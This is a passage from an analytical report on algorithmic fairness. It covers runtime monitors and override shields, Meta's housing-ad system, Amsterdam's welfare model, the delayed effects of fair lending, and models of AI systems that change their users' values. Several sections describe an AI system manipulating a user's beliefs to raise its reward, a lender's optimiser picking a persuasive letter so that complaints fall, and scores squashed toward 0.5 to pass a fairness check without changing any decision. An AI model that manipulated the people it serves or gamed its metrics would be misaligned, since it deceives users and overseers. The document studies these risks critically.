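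Models trained with the respondents' tolerances broke the rule much less often than models trained with a looser tolerance of 0.10. In one comparison, violations fell from 22% to 3%, while accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.2%. These models measured similarity partly by features that the annotators' distance had not used. The results therefore show that a model can follow such a numerical rule, but not that the respondents would have approved of its scores.

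Shah also tried a much easier way to comply, which was to take the model with 22% violations and move every score nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5. A score of 0.9 became 0.54, and a score of 0.2 became 0.47. The violations disappeared, and accuracy stayed at 68.1% because every score remained on the same side of 0.5, leaving every yes-or-no decision unchanged. But the scores became almost useless as estimates of risk. A lender who approves everyone above 0.5 could satisfy a panel in the same way without changing any decisions, unless the auditors saw each applicant's real chance of getting a loan, which would be either 0 or 1.

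## Monitoring and correcting a system while it runs

Auditors who object to particular decisions may notice things nobody thought to measure, but they see only some of the cases. Software can check every decision against a stated criterion and override decisions when the gap between groups grows too wide. Most such software only corrects decisions to fit a criterion people have already chosen. A few designs also allow new criteria, but people still have to supply them.

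### Estimating a gap from a stream of decisions

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, model each decision as a coin toss, where heads is an approval, tails is a refusal, and the coin's bias is the probability of approval. A lender with two groups of applicants has one coin for each group, and its demographic parity gap is the difference between the two biases. A monitor is a program that estimates the biases from the tosses alone.

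If a coin never changes, the monitor can use the share of approvals so far as its estimate. After t decisions, the estimate is within ε of the true bias, except for a small chance of error δ:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2t)

With δ at 5%, ε is 13.6 percentage points after 100 decisions and 4.3 points after 1,000. This bound holds for a single check at a time fixed in advance. A monitor that applies this bound after every decision could be wrong each time, and if it runs forever it will almost surely be wrong at some point. A regulator who acts on any alarm therefore needs a wider bound that holds at all times simultaneously, which Cano and colleagues also provide.

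Suppose the lender approves 60% of applicants in A and 48% in B, a gap of 12 points. Applying the two bounds to both groups, with a total chance of error of 5%, gives these ranges for the true gap:

| Applications from each group | Range from one planned check | Range that holds at every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 to 21.4 points | −7.6 to 31.6 points |
| 10,000 | 9.0 to 15.0 points | 5.6 to 18.4 points |

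After 1,000 applications from each group, the continuous monitor still can't rule out that the lender treats the groups alike. A small lender might need years to collect enough decisions for a firm conclusion.

The monitor needs no such estimate for the gap in past decisions, because it can count them. Equal opportunity is harder to monitor because it depends on which refused applicants would have repaid. The paper's loan example follows a common assumption that the lender eventually learns whether each applicant would have repaid.

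### When the decision process changes

These bounds assume that the coins stay the same. Cano and colleagues show how a monitor can go wrong when a process switches between two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time. The process usually keeps the same coin for a long time but eventually uses each equally often, so half of all tosses are heads. A monitor that starts during a long stretch with the first coin will report a rate of heads near 90%, with a narrow margin of error. A lender that alternates between lenient and strict periods could mislead a monitor in the same way.

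The monitor can allow for this if it is given an upper limit, m, on the process's mixing time, which is roughly how many decisions it takes for the starting point to stop mattering. For a simple approval rate, the error bound is then 3√m times as wide. If m is 100, the bound is 30 times as wide, and the monitor needs 900 times as many decisions to be equally precise.

Another method works when each decision changes the next probability by a known amount, for example when every approval slightly lowers the chance of the next one because the lender has less money left. The monitor subtracts the known changes from what it observes, estimates the starting probability, and then adds the changes back. Both methods require some knowledge of how the process changes. Without any assumptions, the long-run rate is impossible to monitor, because a lender that has refused everybody so far could start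 approving everybody tomorrow.

An average over many decisions can also hide a recent change. If a lender had no gap for 9,000 decisions and a gap of 20 points for the next 1,000, its average gap over all 10,000 would be 2 points. Cano and colleagues suggest that future monitors could give older decisions less weight, although this would make the estimate noisier.

### Choosing a repair

After an alarm is confirmed, someone must decide what to fix. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues use 2,000 invented loan applicants to show how much this choice matters. At first, income alone determines who should get a loan, and income is unrelated to age. The data then drift so that older applicants tend to have lower incomes and age itself affects who should get a loan.

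| Model | Approved, 40 and over | Approved, under 40 | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before the drift | 57.8% | 51.9% | 1.11 | 100% |
| Original, after the drift | 36.1% | 72.3% | 0.50 | 91.5% |
| Retrained for accuracy | 25.3% | 78.6% | 0.32 | 100% |
| Adjusted for equal approval | 45.4% | 43.7% | 1.04 | 71.8% |

Retraining on recent data is the usual response to drift, and here it restores accuracy but widens the gap. The model in the last row nearly closes the gap but gets more than a quarter of decisions wrong. That probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by equalizing approval rates. Motta and colleagues searched simple models for the smallest gap, allowing accuracy to fall by up to 30%, rather than for the most accurate model with a small gap.

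The two repairs serve different goals, so a lender that automatically retrains for accuracy whenever its monitor detects drift may move further from its fairness criterion each time.

### Shields that override decisions

A fairness shield is a program that can reverse a decision-maker's decision before it takes effect. Suppose two companies bid equally for advertising space on a website, so each should get about half of the ads, and any share from 40% to 60% is tolerable. The simplest shield intervenes only when the next decision would break the limit. If company A has had 40 of the first 100 ads and the website picks company B next, A's share would fall to 40 in 101, just under 40%, so the shield shows A's ad instead.

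This keeps A's share within the limits but may leave it close to 40% forever. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, propose a shield that intervenes at random, and more often as the share moves away from a chosen pivot. The name comes from physics, where a ball in a bowl has more energy the higher up the side it is. One of their energy functions gives the probability of overriding a decision that would move the share further from a pivot of 50%:

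probability = 4 × (share − 0.5)²

If A's share is 60%, the shield replaces 4% of A's ads with B's. At 70%, it replaces 16%.

If the website picks A 65% of the time, its decisions push A's share up while the shield's overrides push it down, and the share settles at 61.5%, where the two effects balance. To bring the share to exactly 50%, the shield has to override 15% of all decisions in the long run, the difference between 65% and 50%. The designer can achieve this with a steeper function and a pivot below 50%.

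The long-term guarantee is that the share almost surely converges to the chosen value, provided that the decision-maker's own probability stays fixed. The shield can estimate that probability as it goes. The short-term guarantee limits the chance of being outside the tolerated range at any given time. For a range of 40% to 60% and a long-run share of 50%, the chance after t decisions is at most

2 × exp(−t / 3200)

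This formula gives no guarantee for the first 2,200 decisions, and its limit falls to 5% only after about 11,800. Actual performance is much better, and Cano and colleagues calculate the early risk directly instead of using the formula.

If the decision-maker changes unpredictably, for example because engineers retrain it, a shield of this kind cannot guarantee that the share converges to a single value, but it can guarantee a range. The function above eventually keeps the share between 25% and 75%, even if the website always picks the same company. A much steeper function from the same paper narrows the range to about 43% to 57%, but makes the shield intervene more often when the share is only slightly off.

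### What the shields cost in tests

The same method works for a gap between two groups. Cano and colleagues tested it on three standard datasets of criminal defendants (COMPAS), incomes in the US census and German credit applicants. They trained 18 decision-makers, some already designed to be fair, and had them judge people one at a time. The shields had to keep the gap in approval rates within 15 percentage points in the short term, and the energy shield also had a long-term target of 7.5 points. The researchers compared these with two earlier shields, StaticFair and Dynamic, which are designed to bring the gap within 15 points by the end of each fixed period.

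| Shield | Average gap a third of the way through | Average gap at the end | Decisions overridden out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 4.3 points | 2.6 points | 25 |
| StaticFair | 4.5 points | 3.6 points | 24 |
| Dynamic | 7.2 points | 7.2 points | 6 |

On average, the energy shield ended with the smallest gap and made about as many overrides as StaticFair. But for German credit applicants compared by gender, it hardly intervened and ended with a larger gap than StaticFair for all three decision-makers. In one of those cases, it missed its own long-term target with a gap of 9.5 points. The Dynamic shield made a quarter as many overrides and still met the 15-point limit on average, so an organisation that is content with 15 points may prefer it.

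Counting overrides also gives little information about whose decisions the shield reverses. The shield acts on the group's record, regardless of the strength of the individual application. A creditworthy applicant in A could be refused a loan because the lender has recently approved many others in A, even though an identical applicant got one the week before. This violates individual fairness, and the applicant would find the reason hard to accept. Cano and colleagues (2025) mention a gentler option, shifting the approval threshold for one group. This limits the changes to people near the threshold, but it still treats equally qualified people in different groups differently.

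### Giving a shield a new target

An operator can change a shield's tolerance by entering a new number, so a shield can apply a reweighting that somebody else has decided on. However, the running average responds slowly to the change. Suppose company A has had 40% of 10,000 ads, which the old rule allowed, and a new rule requires at least half. Even if the shield shows only A's ads, it takes 2,000 in a row to reach 50%. If the decisions were about loans, everyone who applied just after a reform would bear the burden of correcting for decisions made under the old rule.

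The operator can avoid this by restarting the count when the rule changes, or by applying the rule to the current probability of approval, which can change immediately. Cano and colleagues' most general guarantees for running averages assume that at least one value counts as fair under every target the shield will ever have. That assumption is reasonable if people only adjust a tolerance. But if the share had to be between 40% and 45% at first and between 55% and 60% later, no value would satisfy both rules, and the guarantees would not apply.

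Someone also has to choose the burn-in time, which is how long the shield may run before it has to meet the short-term target. The shield needs this time partly because the approval rate can take only a few values at first. After four applicants, it can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so no shield could keep it between 60% and 70%. But Cano and colleagues recognise that choosing the burn-in time is also a value judgement. They give the example of a college that waits two years before evaluating a shield on admissions, by which time it has admitted or rejected two years of applicants.

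### A supermarket whose rules change

Some researchers have tried to design systems that allow for new requirements. In *On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems*, Farahani, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) argue that software often treats people unfairly because nobody specified what fairness required. They describe each requirement by the stakeholders who set it or are affected by it, the policy that carries it out, and the resources it concerns. A policy combines a condition with an action, such as "if the shopper is under 65 and it is between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., remove the item from the basket".

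Their example is an online supermarket during a pandemic. At first, its only requirement is that all shoppers have equal access to items. Then demand surges, queues form, and people unused to online shopping struggle to get in, so the supermarket gives elderly shoppers priority between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. on working days. When stocks run low, it limits everyone to 20 items per trip. Finally, the government requires it to sell health-related items without restriction. Someone buying 25 health-related items now breaks the supermarket's limit, but the government's rule allows the purchase.

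The software repeatedly monitors the shop, analyses which requirements the shop is failing to meet, plans a response and carries it out. To find conflicts, it looks for requirements that affect the same resources or people. For example, it can give elderly shoppers priority either by removing items from younger shoppers' baskets or by sending those shoppers away from the site. Removing items would change orders that the government's rule also covers, so the software favours sending the younger shoppers away.

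This choice shows a weakness in the method. A 40-year-old who can't enter the shop at 11 a.m. can't buy medicine there either, so sending people away breaks the government's rule at least as badly as removing items from their baskets. The software doesn't detect this conflict because it compares the lists of resources, and the shopper's order is not on the list for this action. To detect it, the software would need information about why the government made the rule.

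In the example, the 20-item limit is arguably a correction, because it serves the original aim of equal access in a shortage, while priority for the elderly is a new criterion that qualifies the old one. In both cases, Farahani and colleagues assume that people have already stated the requirement precisely. They argue that involving people in every change is impractical, but their design would automate only the choice between ways of meeting requirements that people have set.

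The paper describes the design but does not test it, and it leaves the adaptation techniques to future work. It also notes that conflicts multiply as requirements are added. Four requirements form 6 pairs that could conflict, and 40 form 780. Getting better information can also mean collecting personal data, since a shop that gives priority to elderly customers has to know every customer's age.

In *Dynamic Fairness*, Stillwell (2026) proposes AI systems that could evolve with society's understanding of justice through "an ongoing process of moral adaptation". The framework combines causal reasoning, adaptive mechanisms and what Stillwell calls counterfactual governance. Stillwell supports it with conceptual analysis, a formal statement of the problem and synthetic examples, which make a case for building such systems but are not evidence that they work. Stillwell also acknowledges significant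 risks and difficulties in putting the framework into practice.

### Meta's housing advertisements

The best-documented system of this kind in large-scale use is Meta's Variance Reduction System, which resulted from a lawsuit. In June 2022 the US government accused Meta, the owner of Facebook, of discriminating in how it delivered housing ads. Advertisers choose an eligible audience, but Meta's software predicts which of those people will find an ad most relevant. The government alleged that these predictions relied partly on data related to sex and race, so that the people who saw an ad differed from the people who were eligible to see it. Under a settlement the same month, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, stopped using one of its targeting tools for housing ads and agreed to build the new system. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) describes the system's launch for US housing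 ads in January 2023.

Once enough people have seen an ad, Meta's system compares the audience so far with the eligible audience, according to Arab News' *Meta introduces AI ad-targeting system in US to limit discrimination* (2023). It repeats the measurement regularly and adjusts delivery to bring the two audiences closer together (Meta, 2023). The difference between them is called the variance. For sex, it is the share of views that would have to move from one sex to the other to make the audiences match. If women are half of the eligible audience but account for only 38% of an ad's views, the variance is 12%.

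The targets allow some individual ads to miss the limit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the targets cover the vast majority of housing ads. By the end of 2023, Meta had to reduce the variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of those ads for sex and 81.0% for estimated race or ethnicity. Nearly one in five of those ads could therefore exceed the limit for estimated race or ethnicity without Meta breaching the agreement.

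The consulting firm Guidehouse, an outside reviewer, verified that Meta met the targets for both sex and estimated race or ethnicity between May and August 2024. In an earlier Guidehouse report, 81.3% of ads had a variance of 10% or less for estimated race or ethnicity, but only 58.8% had a variance of 5% or less. If the parties had set the limit at 5% and kept the required share of ads the same, Meta would have failed by a wide margin with the same system.

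*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real ads and found that it does reduce variance. But it also raises what advertisers pay for each person they reach, so fewer people see an ad on a given budget. The study identifies three weaknesses in the terms of the settlement:

- The settlement counts views and not people. If 500 men see an ad once and 100 women see it five times each, the views are perfectly balanced, but five times as many men have heard about the home.
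- It allows levelling down. An ad that reaches 600 men and 400 women can achieve balance by reaching 200 fewer men, which helps no woman find a home.
- It allows Meta to apply the system only to small advertisers. This concerns what the terms permit, since the Justice Department said that the system would cover all housing ads.

The researchers also tried their own approach, which reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less. The higher cost therefore resulted from how Meta met the requirement and was not an unavoidable consequence of fairness.

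The software makes corrections, but people have made every deeper change to the arrangement. The Justice Department and Meta agreed on the limits and on the stages for meeting them. Ebadolahi (2025) explains in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that Meta volunteered to extend the system to employment and credit ads. The system applies only when advertisers themselves say that their ad belongs to one of these categories. Ebadolahi also recommends asking users which ads about economic opportunities they want to see. The current system gives users no way to state these preferences, since it judges fairness against the advertiser's eligible audience.

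By January 2025, the department's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, listed five reports by Guidehouse. The system was still in use in July 2025, when Ebadolahi's report appeared. The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026. Unless the parties or the court extended that oversight, Meta can now decide whether to keep the limits, and the software works the same way whether or not a court is enforcing them.

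### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. In a joint investigation published in 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported that an early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers changed how much each past case counted in training, which nearly removed the difference in tests on past cases. This was a correction rather than a revision of the fairness criterion, because the developers still aimed to spread wrongful flags evenly.

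In 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on new applications, measuring both its bias and its usefulness. The bias had reversed, so the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November.

A correction that works on old records can therefore fail on new applicants. A runtime monitor might have helped catch the reversal, but not quickly. The city learns that a flag was wrong only after an investigation, and a short pilot produces few investigations, so the monitor's error bounds would be wide. A shield could have evened out the flags between groups by overriding some of them, but it would not have made the model better at finding the right applications.

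A council that represents welfare recipients had also objected to the project itself, partly because its members were concerned that the city was treating people who asked for help as suspects. Equal error rates across groups would not answer that objection, because the city could still be treating every applicant as a suspect.

### What software decides and what people supply

| Design | What the software decides | What people supply |
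|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Whether a gap exceeds a limit | The measure, the limit and assumptions about how the process can change |
| Energy shield | Which decisions to override | The short-term and long-term targets and the burn-in time |
| Adaptive requirements (untested) | Which action meets a rule with the fewest conflicts | The rules and the lists of people and resources they affect |
| Meta's system | How to deliver each ad | The 10% limit, the required share of ads and the types of ad covered |
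| Smart Check | Which applications to flag | The fairness test, the correction and the decision to stop |

Some systems already automate measurement and correction, but people still initiate reweighting and replacement. Engineers could connect the two more closely, for example by having a shield take its tolerance from an annual survey or a panel's objections. The tolerance would then change without a new decision by an official. But someone would still have to choose whom to survey, what to ask and how large a shift in the answers should change the tolerance, and those choices would become part of the criterion.

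## Systems that change the people and values they respond to

A monitor compares a lender's decisions with a limit but does not account for how those decisions affect future applicants. A loan changes the finances of the person who gets it, so next year's applicants depend partly on this year's decisions. Years of dealing with a lender may also change what people expect from it and what they complain about. If so, a lender that uses surveys or complaints to set its tolerance is responding to opinions it helped form.

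### Loans that raise or lower a score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a lender whose decisions change credit scores. Borrowers who repay gain points and borrowers who default lose points, while people the lender refuses keep the score they had. If an applicant would repay with probability ρ, a loan changes their expected score by

Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

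where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the loss from defaulting. In their simulations, repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150, so the expected change is 225ρ − 150. It is positive only for applicants with a better than two-in-three chance of repaying. A lender that earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default is more cautious, because it expects a profit only above 80%. People between 67% and 80% would tend to gain from loans that the lender has no financial reason to make, and a fairness constraint can help by getting them those loans.

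Suppose group B has 100 applicants and an unconstrained lender approves 40 of them, each with a 90% chance of repaying. These borrowers gain an average of 52.5 points each, which raises the group's average by 21. Demographic parity then requires 20 more loans in B, and their effect on the group's average depends on how likely the next 20 applicants are to repay.

| Repayment chance of the 20 extra borrowers | Expected change for each of them | Change in B's average score | Effect of the constraint |
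|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | +18.75 | +24.75 | Helps |
| 67% | 0 | +21 | Does nothing |
| 50% | −37.5 | +13.5 | Harms, compared with no constraint |
| 10% | −127.5 | −4.5 | Harms, and B's average falls |

Liu and colleagues prove that, in their model of lending, both demographic parity and equal opportunity can cause a group's average score to rise, stagnate or fall. An unconstrained lender never lowers a group's average score in the model, but this result assumes that borrowers can expect to gain from every loan the lender expects to profit from. The assumption is plausible when the lender risks the whole sum to earn only the interest, but it would fail for a lender that makes money from people whose finances it damages.

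Demographic parity is riskiest for a small disadvantaged group, because the lender then sets the common approval rate mainly to suit the majority. Equal opportunity, which equalises the share of repayers approved in each group, can instead mean fewer loans in B if the unconstrained lender already approves a larger share of repayers in B than in A.

The researchers also ran the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the expected average score of the Black group, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as unconstrained lending. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, neither criterion caused a decline. Fairness constraints also do better if the lender underestimates how many people in group B would repay, because the extra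 loans then go to people who are more likely to repay than the lender thinks.

The model covers a single round and treats a credit score as a measure of well-being, though a loan that pays for an operation may be worth a lower score. It still shows a weakness in runtime correction, because in the last row of the table a monitor of approval rates would report perfect parity while B's average score fell. *FairSense* (2025) describes how this can continue. A lender meets demographic parity at launch, but a feedback loop then pushes down scores in the group that started lower. The strength of the loop depends partly on the lender's threshold and partly on things the lender doesn't control, such as how much a default lowers a score.

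### Whether fairness pays for itself later

Lending that loses money at first can become profitable over several rounds. A borrower with a 75% chance of repaying costs the lender 0.25 on average. Suppose repaying raises her chance of repaying the next loan to 90%, which makes that loan worth 0.5 to the lender on average. If the lender offers a second loan only to people who repaid the first, it expects to earn −0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.125 per initial borrower over both rounds.

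In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) define the price of fairness as the share of its maximum profit that a lender gives up, in the worst case, to keep the gap between two groups' average scores within a tolerance. They prove that in a single round, this price approaches 100% as the tolerance shrinks to zero, even if the groups start with almost the same distribution of scores. Over many rounds, it can fall close to zero under an "investment" policy. The lender approves people in both groups whose scores should rise, including some who will probably lose it money at first, and keeps lending to those who repay. Those borrowers eventually reach the top score, where the lender earns the most.

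The proof needs strong assumptions. If scores run from 0 to 100 and group A's relevant advantage is 5 points, everyone who gets a loan must have a default risk no higher than a small fraction of 5%. The borrower with a 25% risk is far above that limit. Each gain in score must also cut the risk by at least two-thirds. Jabbari and Wang prove a second version without these two conditions, but in that version each person gets many loans before their score changes. The number is about 70 if scores rise by 2 points or fall by 1 and there are 100 rounds. In both versions, people never get a loan if it would probably lower their score, so the tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for them.

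In Jabbari and Wang's simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, the investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than the three policies they compared it with, even though the default risks did not follow the pattern the first proof requires. But they acknowledge that a real lender would have to survive the early losses.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a lender would have done better to choose a fairer policy. They take the policies with the best available trade-offs between profit and fairness on past data, then compare how each performs on the population that results from using it. Fairness means a low rejection rate for the worse-off group. They prove that giving fairness only a small weight is a mistake whenever a borderline applicant in that group becomes more valuable to the lender after a loan than after a refusal.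 This can happen because an applicant who repays becomes a better customer, while the lender can turn down a defaulter's next application. Some fairer policy then leaves neither the lender nor the group worse off, and at least one of them better off.

They tested this on the same kind of US credit data, with a default costing five times what a repaid loan earns. With no weight on fairness, Black applicants needed a score of about 655.

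| Points gained by repaying | Smallest weight on fairness (0 to 1) that is not a mistake | Score Black applicants need at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

The threshold for white applicants stayed the same. The result changed when fairness meant equalising the two groups' rejection rates, because the lender could then also narrow the gap by rejecting more white applicants, who made up 88% of the sample. When applicants gained 75 points for repaying, the lender lost more on white applicants than it gained on Black applicants, and its later losses were lowest when it ignored fairness.

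The comparison counts only the lender's costs one round ahead, after scores have changed, so it leaves out the lender's losses on the first loans. It also assumes that a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points, whereas Liu and colleagues assume no change. An applicant with an even chance of repaying loses an average of 37.5 points from a loan, which is worse than being refused if refusal leaves the score unchanged, but better if refusal lowers it by 50. A regulator therefore needs data on what happens to refused applicants to tell whether such loans help people.

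A lender that judges itself by accuracy can benefit from harming its borrowers. Suppose an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying gets a loan, defaults, and then has only a 20% chance of repaying the next one. Refusing her is now a mistake 20% of the time instead of 50%, so the lender's accuracy improves because her finances got worse. Valdrighi and colleagues found this effect in a simulation in which defaults lowered scores and repayments never raised them.

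### Gaps the lender cannot see

To use any of these models, a lender needs to know how many people in each group could repay, but it finds out only about the people it approves. In an earlier paper, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, the same three researchers (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) prove that a zero gap among approved applicants doesn't imply a zero gap in the population. Equal opportunity is the extreme case. A lender that measures it only on approved applicants will always find a zero gap, because everyone in that sample got a loan.

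The lender can predict the missing outcomes, but then prediction errors distort the gap. Suppose 60% of applicants in A and 40% in B could repay. The lender refuses 60% of applicants in B and overestimates by 10 percentage points the share of those refused who could repay, while its predictions for A are correct. Its estimate for B as a whole is then 6 points too high, so the gap looks like 14 points instead of 20. If the lender later refuses only 30% of B and makes the same error about them, the measured gap widens to 17 points, though nobody's ability to repay has changed.

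The paper's remedy is a learning algorithm that limits both the measured gap and the effect of prediction errors. It encourages the lender to approve some people partly to learn whether they repay. In partly simulated tests, it was nearly as fair as a system that knew everyone's outcome. However, the people approved this way would bear the consequences if they defaulted.

### Women on company boards

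These models lead to different conclusions partly because they use different measures, such as a group's average score, the gap between two averages or a rejection rate. Schwöbel and Remmers's framework makes such choices explicit by tying an ethical goal to a metric and a model of later effects. It could also help people judge a reform over its whole course.

Their main example starts from a 2013 report for the European Commission, which gives three goals for measures to bring more women onto company boards: improving women's ability to compete for opportunities, limiting the effects of unequal family duties on their careers, and achieving balanced representation in positions of power. The last goal seems to translate into demographic parity. Parity is a long-term goal here rather than a condition on each appointment, because European quotas usually give companies a few years to comply.

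People who share a goal can still disagree about how to reach it. In a 2010 survey, 77% of Europeans wanted more women in management, but only 19% favoured legal quotas, while 44% preferred to encourage companies and public bodies to act. The likely effects of quotas are also disputed. Colleagues may see women appointed under a quota as less competent, whatever their qualifications, but having more women on boards can also encourage others to compete for such jobs.

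Suppose women make up 25% of qualified candidates and a quota brings them to 40% of board members. If the pool of candidates never changes, women's share of the board will drift back towards 25% once the quota ends. Schwöbel and Remmers conclude that parity achieved only through a permanent quota falls short of the goal. They prefer the policies that best improve women's ability to compete, so that parity lasts without help. Some well-meant policies, such as part-time and flexible work, may not do this because they can reinforce the expectation that women will do most of the work at home.

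In this example, thinking about later effects changed the goal from equal numbers to equal numbers that last. The framework can therefore prompt people to replace a criterion as well as help them meet one. The best policy can also depend on the time horizon. Schwöbel and Remmers cite a model by Heidari and Kleinberg (2021) in which the best policy for the present generation gives disadvantaged people no preference, but the best policy for several generations gives them some, because successful parents tend to have successful children.

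Schwöbel and Remmers admit that good models of later effects are hard to build, and that their approach suits governments better than companies with short planning horizons. Their framework also cannot represent a policy that changes what people want from it. A quota might do this if people who grew up with mixed boards came to see them as normal.

### When a system can change its judges

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models systems that can change the standards by which people judge them. A standard model of a learning system has states of the world, actions, and a reward function that scores each action. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their beliefs, preferences and emotions. The score becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the state before action a and s′ is the state after it.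 The system's actions can change θ as well as s, so the same person may later score the same action differently.

In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob objects at first, so he scores the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every later exposure at +100. If leaving him alone earns 0, the total after n exposures compares with that as follows:

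−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

Influencing Bob loses the system 100 over one step and breaks even over two. It gains 100 over three steps and 800 over ten. A system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore influence him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if influence is permanent and raises a person's long-run average score by any fixed amount, a system with a long enough planning horizon will do best by influencing them.

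The same numbers could also fit a case of good teaching. A pupil might hate her first mathematics lesson and enjoy all the later ones, and few people would object to a tutor who persisted. Carroll and colleagues note that, in general, changing the story behind their model without changing the numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For fairness, this means we can't tell from the scores alone whether a system spreads a prejudice or helps people overcome it.

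### Locking in the starting point

One response is to score everything by the values Bob had at the start, so that the system gains nothing by changing them. This works if he starts out opposed to conspiracy theories, but if he already believes them, the system keeps supplying them. If he begins to have doubts, it draws him back in because his original self would have wanted that. Asking Bob again every year may not help, since he will repeat the opinions the system has maintained.

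Optimising for people's initial values can also push them away from those values. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He dislikes the life once he becomes a poet, but the assistant keeps him at it because it still serves his original ambition.

A lender that never revises the criterion in its software makes a simpler version of this mistake, because it keeps applying a standard that people have given up. Lock-in, as Carroll and colleagues use the term, would go further, because the lender's system would also act to stop people from giving up the standard.

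### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose users' values can change.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person's at the end | Any influence succeeds if the person ends up approving |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks in early values and can leave the person unhappy |
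| Natural shifts | What the person would have thought at each moment without the system | Gives up on helping people think better, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, with no influence on how values develop | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and still rewards influence that works at once |
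| Privileged | One chosen set of values | Somebody has to choose it, and the system can still push people away from it |
| Unanimous improvement | Every set of values the person could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective, their own proposal, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person might hold. Under each of the other seven, the system can do something that some version of the person considers worse than having no system. Requiring unanimity avoids this but is very restrictive, and in Bob's case it permits only leaving him alone.

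Shorter planning horizons reduce some kinds of influence but encourage others. A system that plans for two steps gains nothing by converting Bob. But clickbait attracts users immediately and loses their trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it.

These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows how people's values change. They argue that this strengthens their case, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. They don't conclude that helping people whose values change is hopeless. People manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of what is best, and machines might too.

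### Fewer complaints without fairer loans

Carroll and colleagues' model suggests a problem for any lender that treats few complaints as success, though they don't apply it to fairness criteria. Suppose a lender's software chooses which letter to send refused applicants. A neutral letter leads to 100 complaints a month. Another letter says that any gap in earnings is a sign of irresponsibility, even a gap spent caring for a parent. It offends applicants and leads to 150 complaints in the first month, but then they come to accept the idea, and complaints fall to 50 a month.

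After n months, the neutral letter has produced 100n complaints and the persuasive one 50n + 100. The totals are equal after two months, and from the third month the persuasive letter has produced fewer. The lender refuses the same carers throughout. A lender that tried several letters for three months each and kept the one with the fewest complaints would choose the persuasive letter without anyone intending this result.

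A system that learns from auditors' objections could have the same problem if the auditors got used to its decisions. Bechavod and Roth's guarantee of few upheld objections would still hold if the lender had influenced the panel's standards. Their algorithm only adjusts its policy to past objections and repayments, so it doesn't plan to influence anyone. The risk is greater if the lender also decides what auditors see and rewards its staff for a low rate of objections.

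Carroll and colleagues use constructed examples, which can't show whether living with automated decisions really changes what people call fair. In experiments by Maier, Cheung and Lieder, people came to rely more or less on moral rules after seeing how a few of their own choices turned out. This makes some effect plausible, but people subject to automated decisions don't make the choices themselves. A more direct test would randomly assign refused applicants different explanations for the refusal and ask them some months later to judge decisions about other people. Random assignment would separate the effect of the explanation from any general shift in opinion.

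### Safeguards

For lending that changes borrowers' finances, Liu and colleagues suggest that the lender raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible, within a limit on how much profit it gives up. In the earlier example, it would lend to people with a 75% chance of repaying and stop at 67%. This avoids the harm from excessive lending, but it depends on an accurate model of how loans and refusals affect people. It also means refusing some applicants for their own good, even though they may want a loan for reasons unrelated to their credit score.

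Influence on values is harder to guard against. A lender that judged its letters after one month would reject the persuasive one, but it might choose a letter that reduced complaints immediately by hiding how the lender had treated other applicants.

Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between how people's values develop with the system and how they would have developed without it. A regulator could estimate this by comparing the lender's customers with similar people who had never dealt with the lender. The comparison would be impossible if every lender used similar software. Values that develop without the lender's influence aren't necessarily better, because people can also pick up prejudices from rumours or from one another. Even without a lender's influence, opinion might never settle, as in Schaefer's cycling societies.

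The unanimity test could also apply to revisions, so that a lender adopted a new criterion only if it was better under both the old values and the new ones. This would protect group B from a cap that people came to support after a hostile campaign. It would also block the reform for carers if all gaps in earnings counted the same under the old values, since there would then be no reason to favour a carer over a seasonal worker with the same record.

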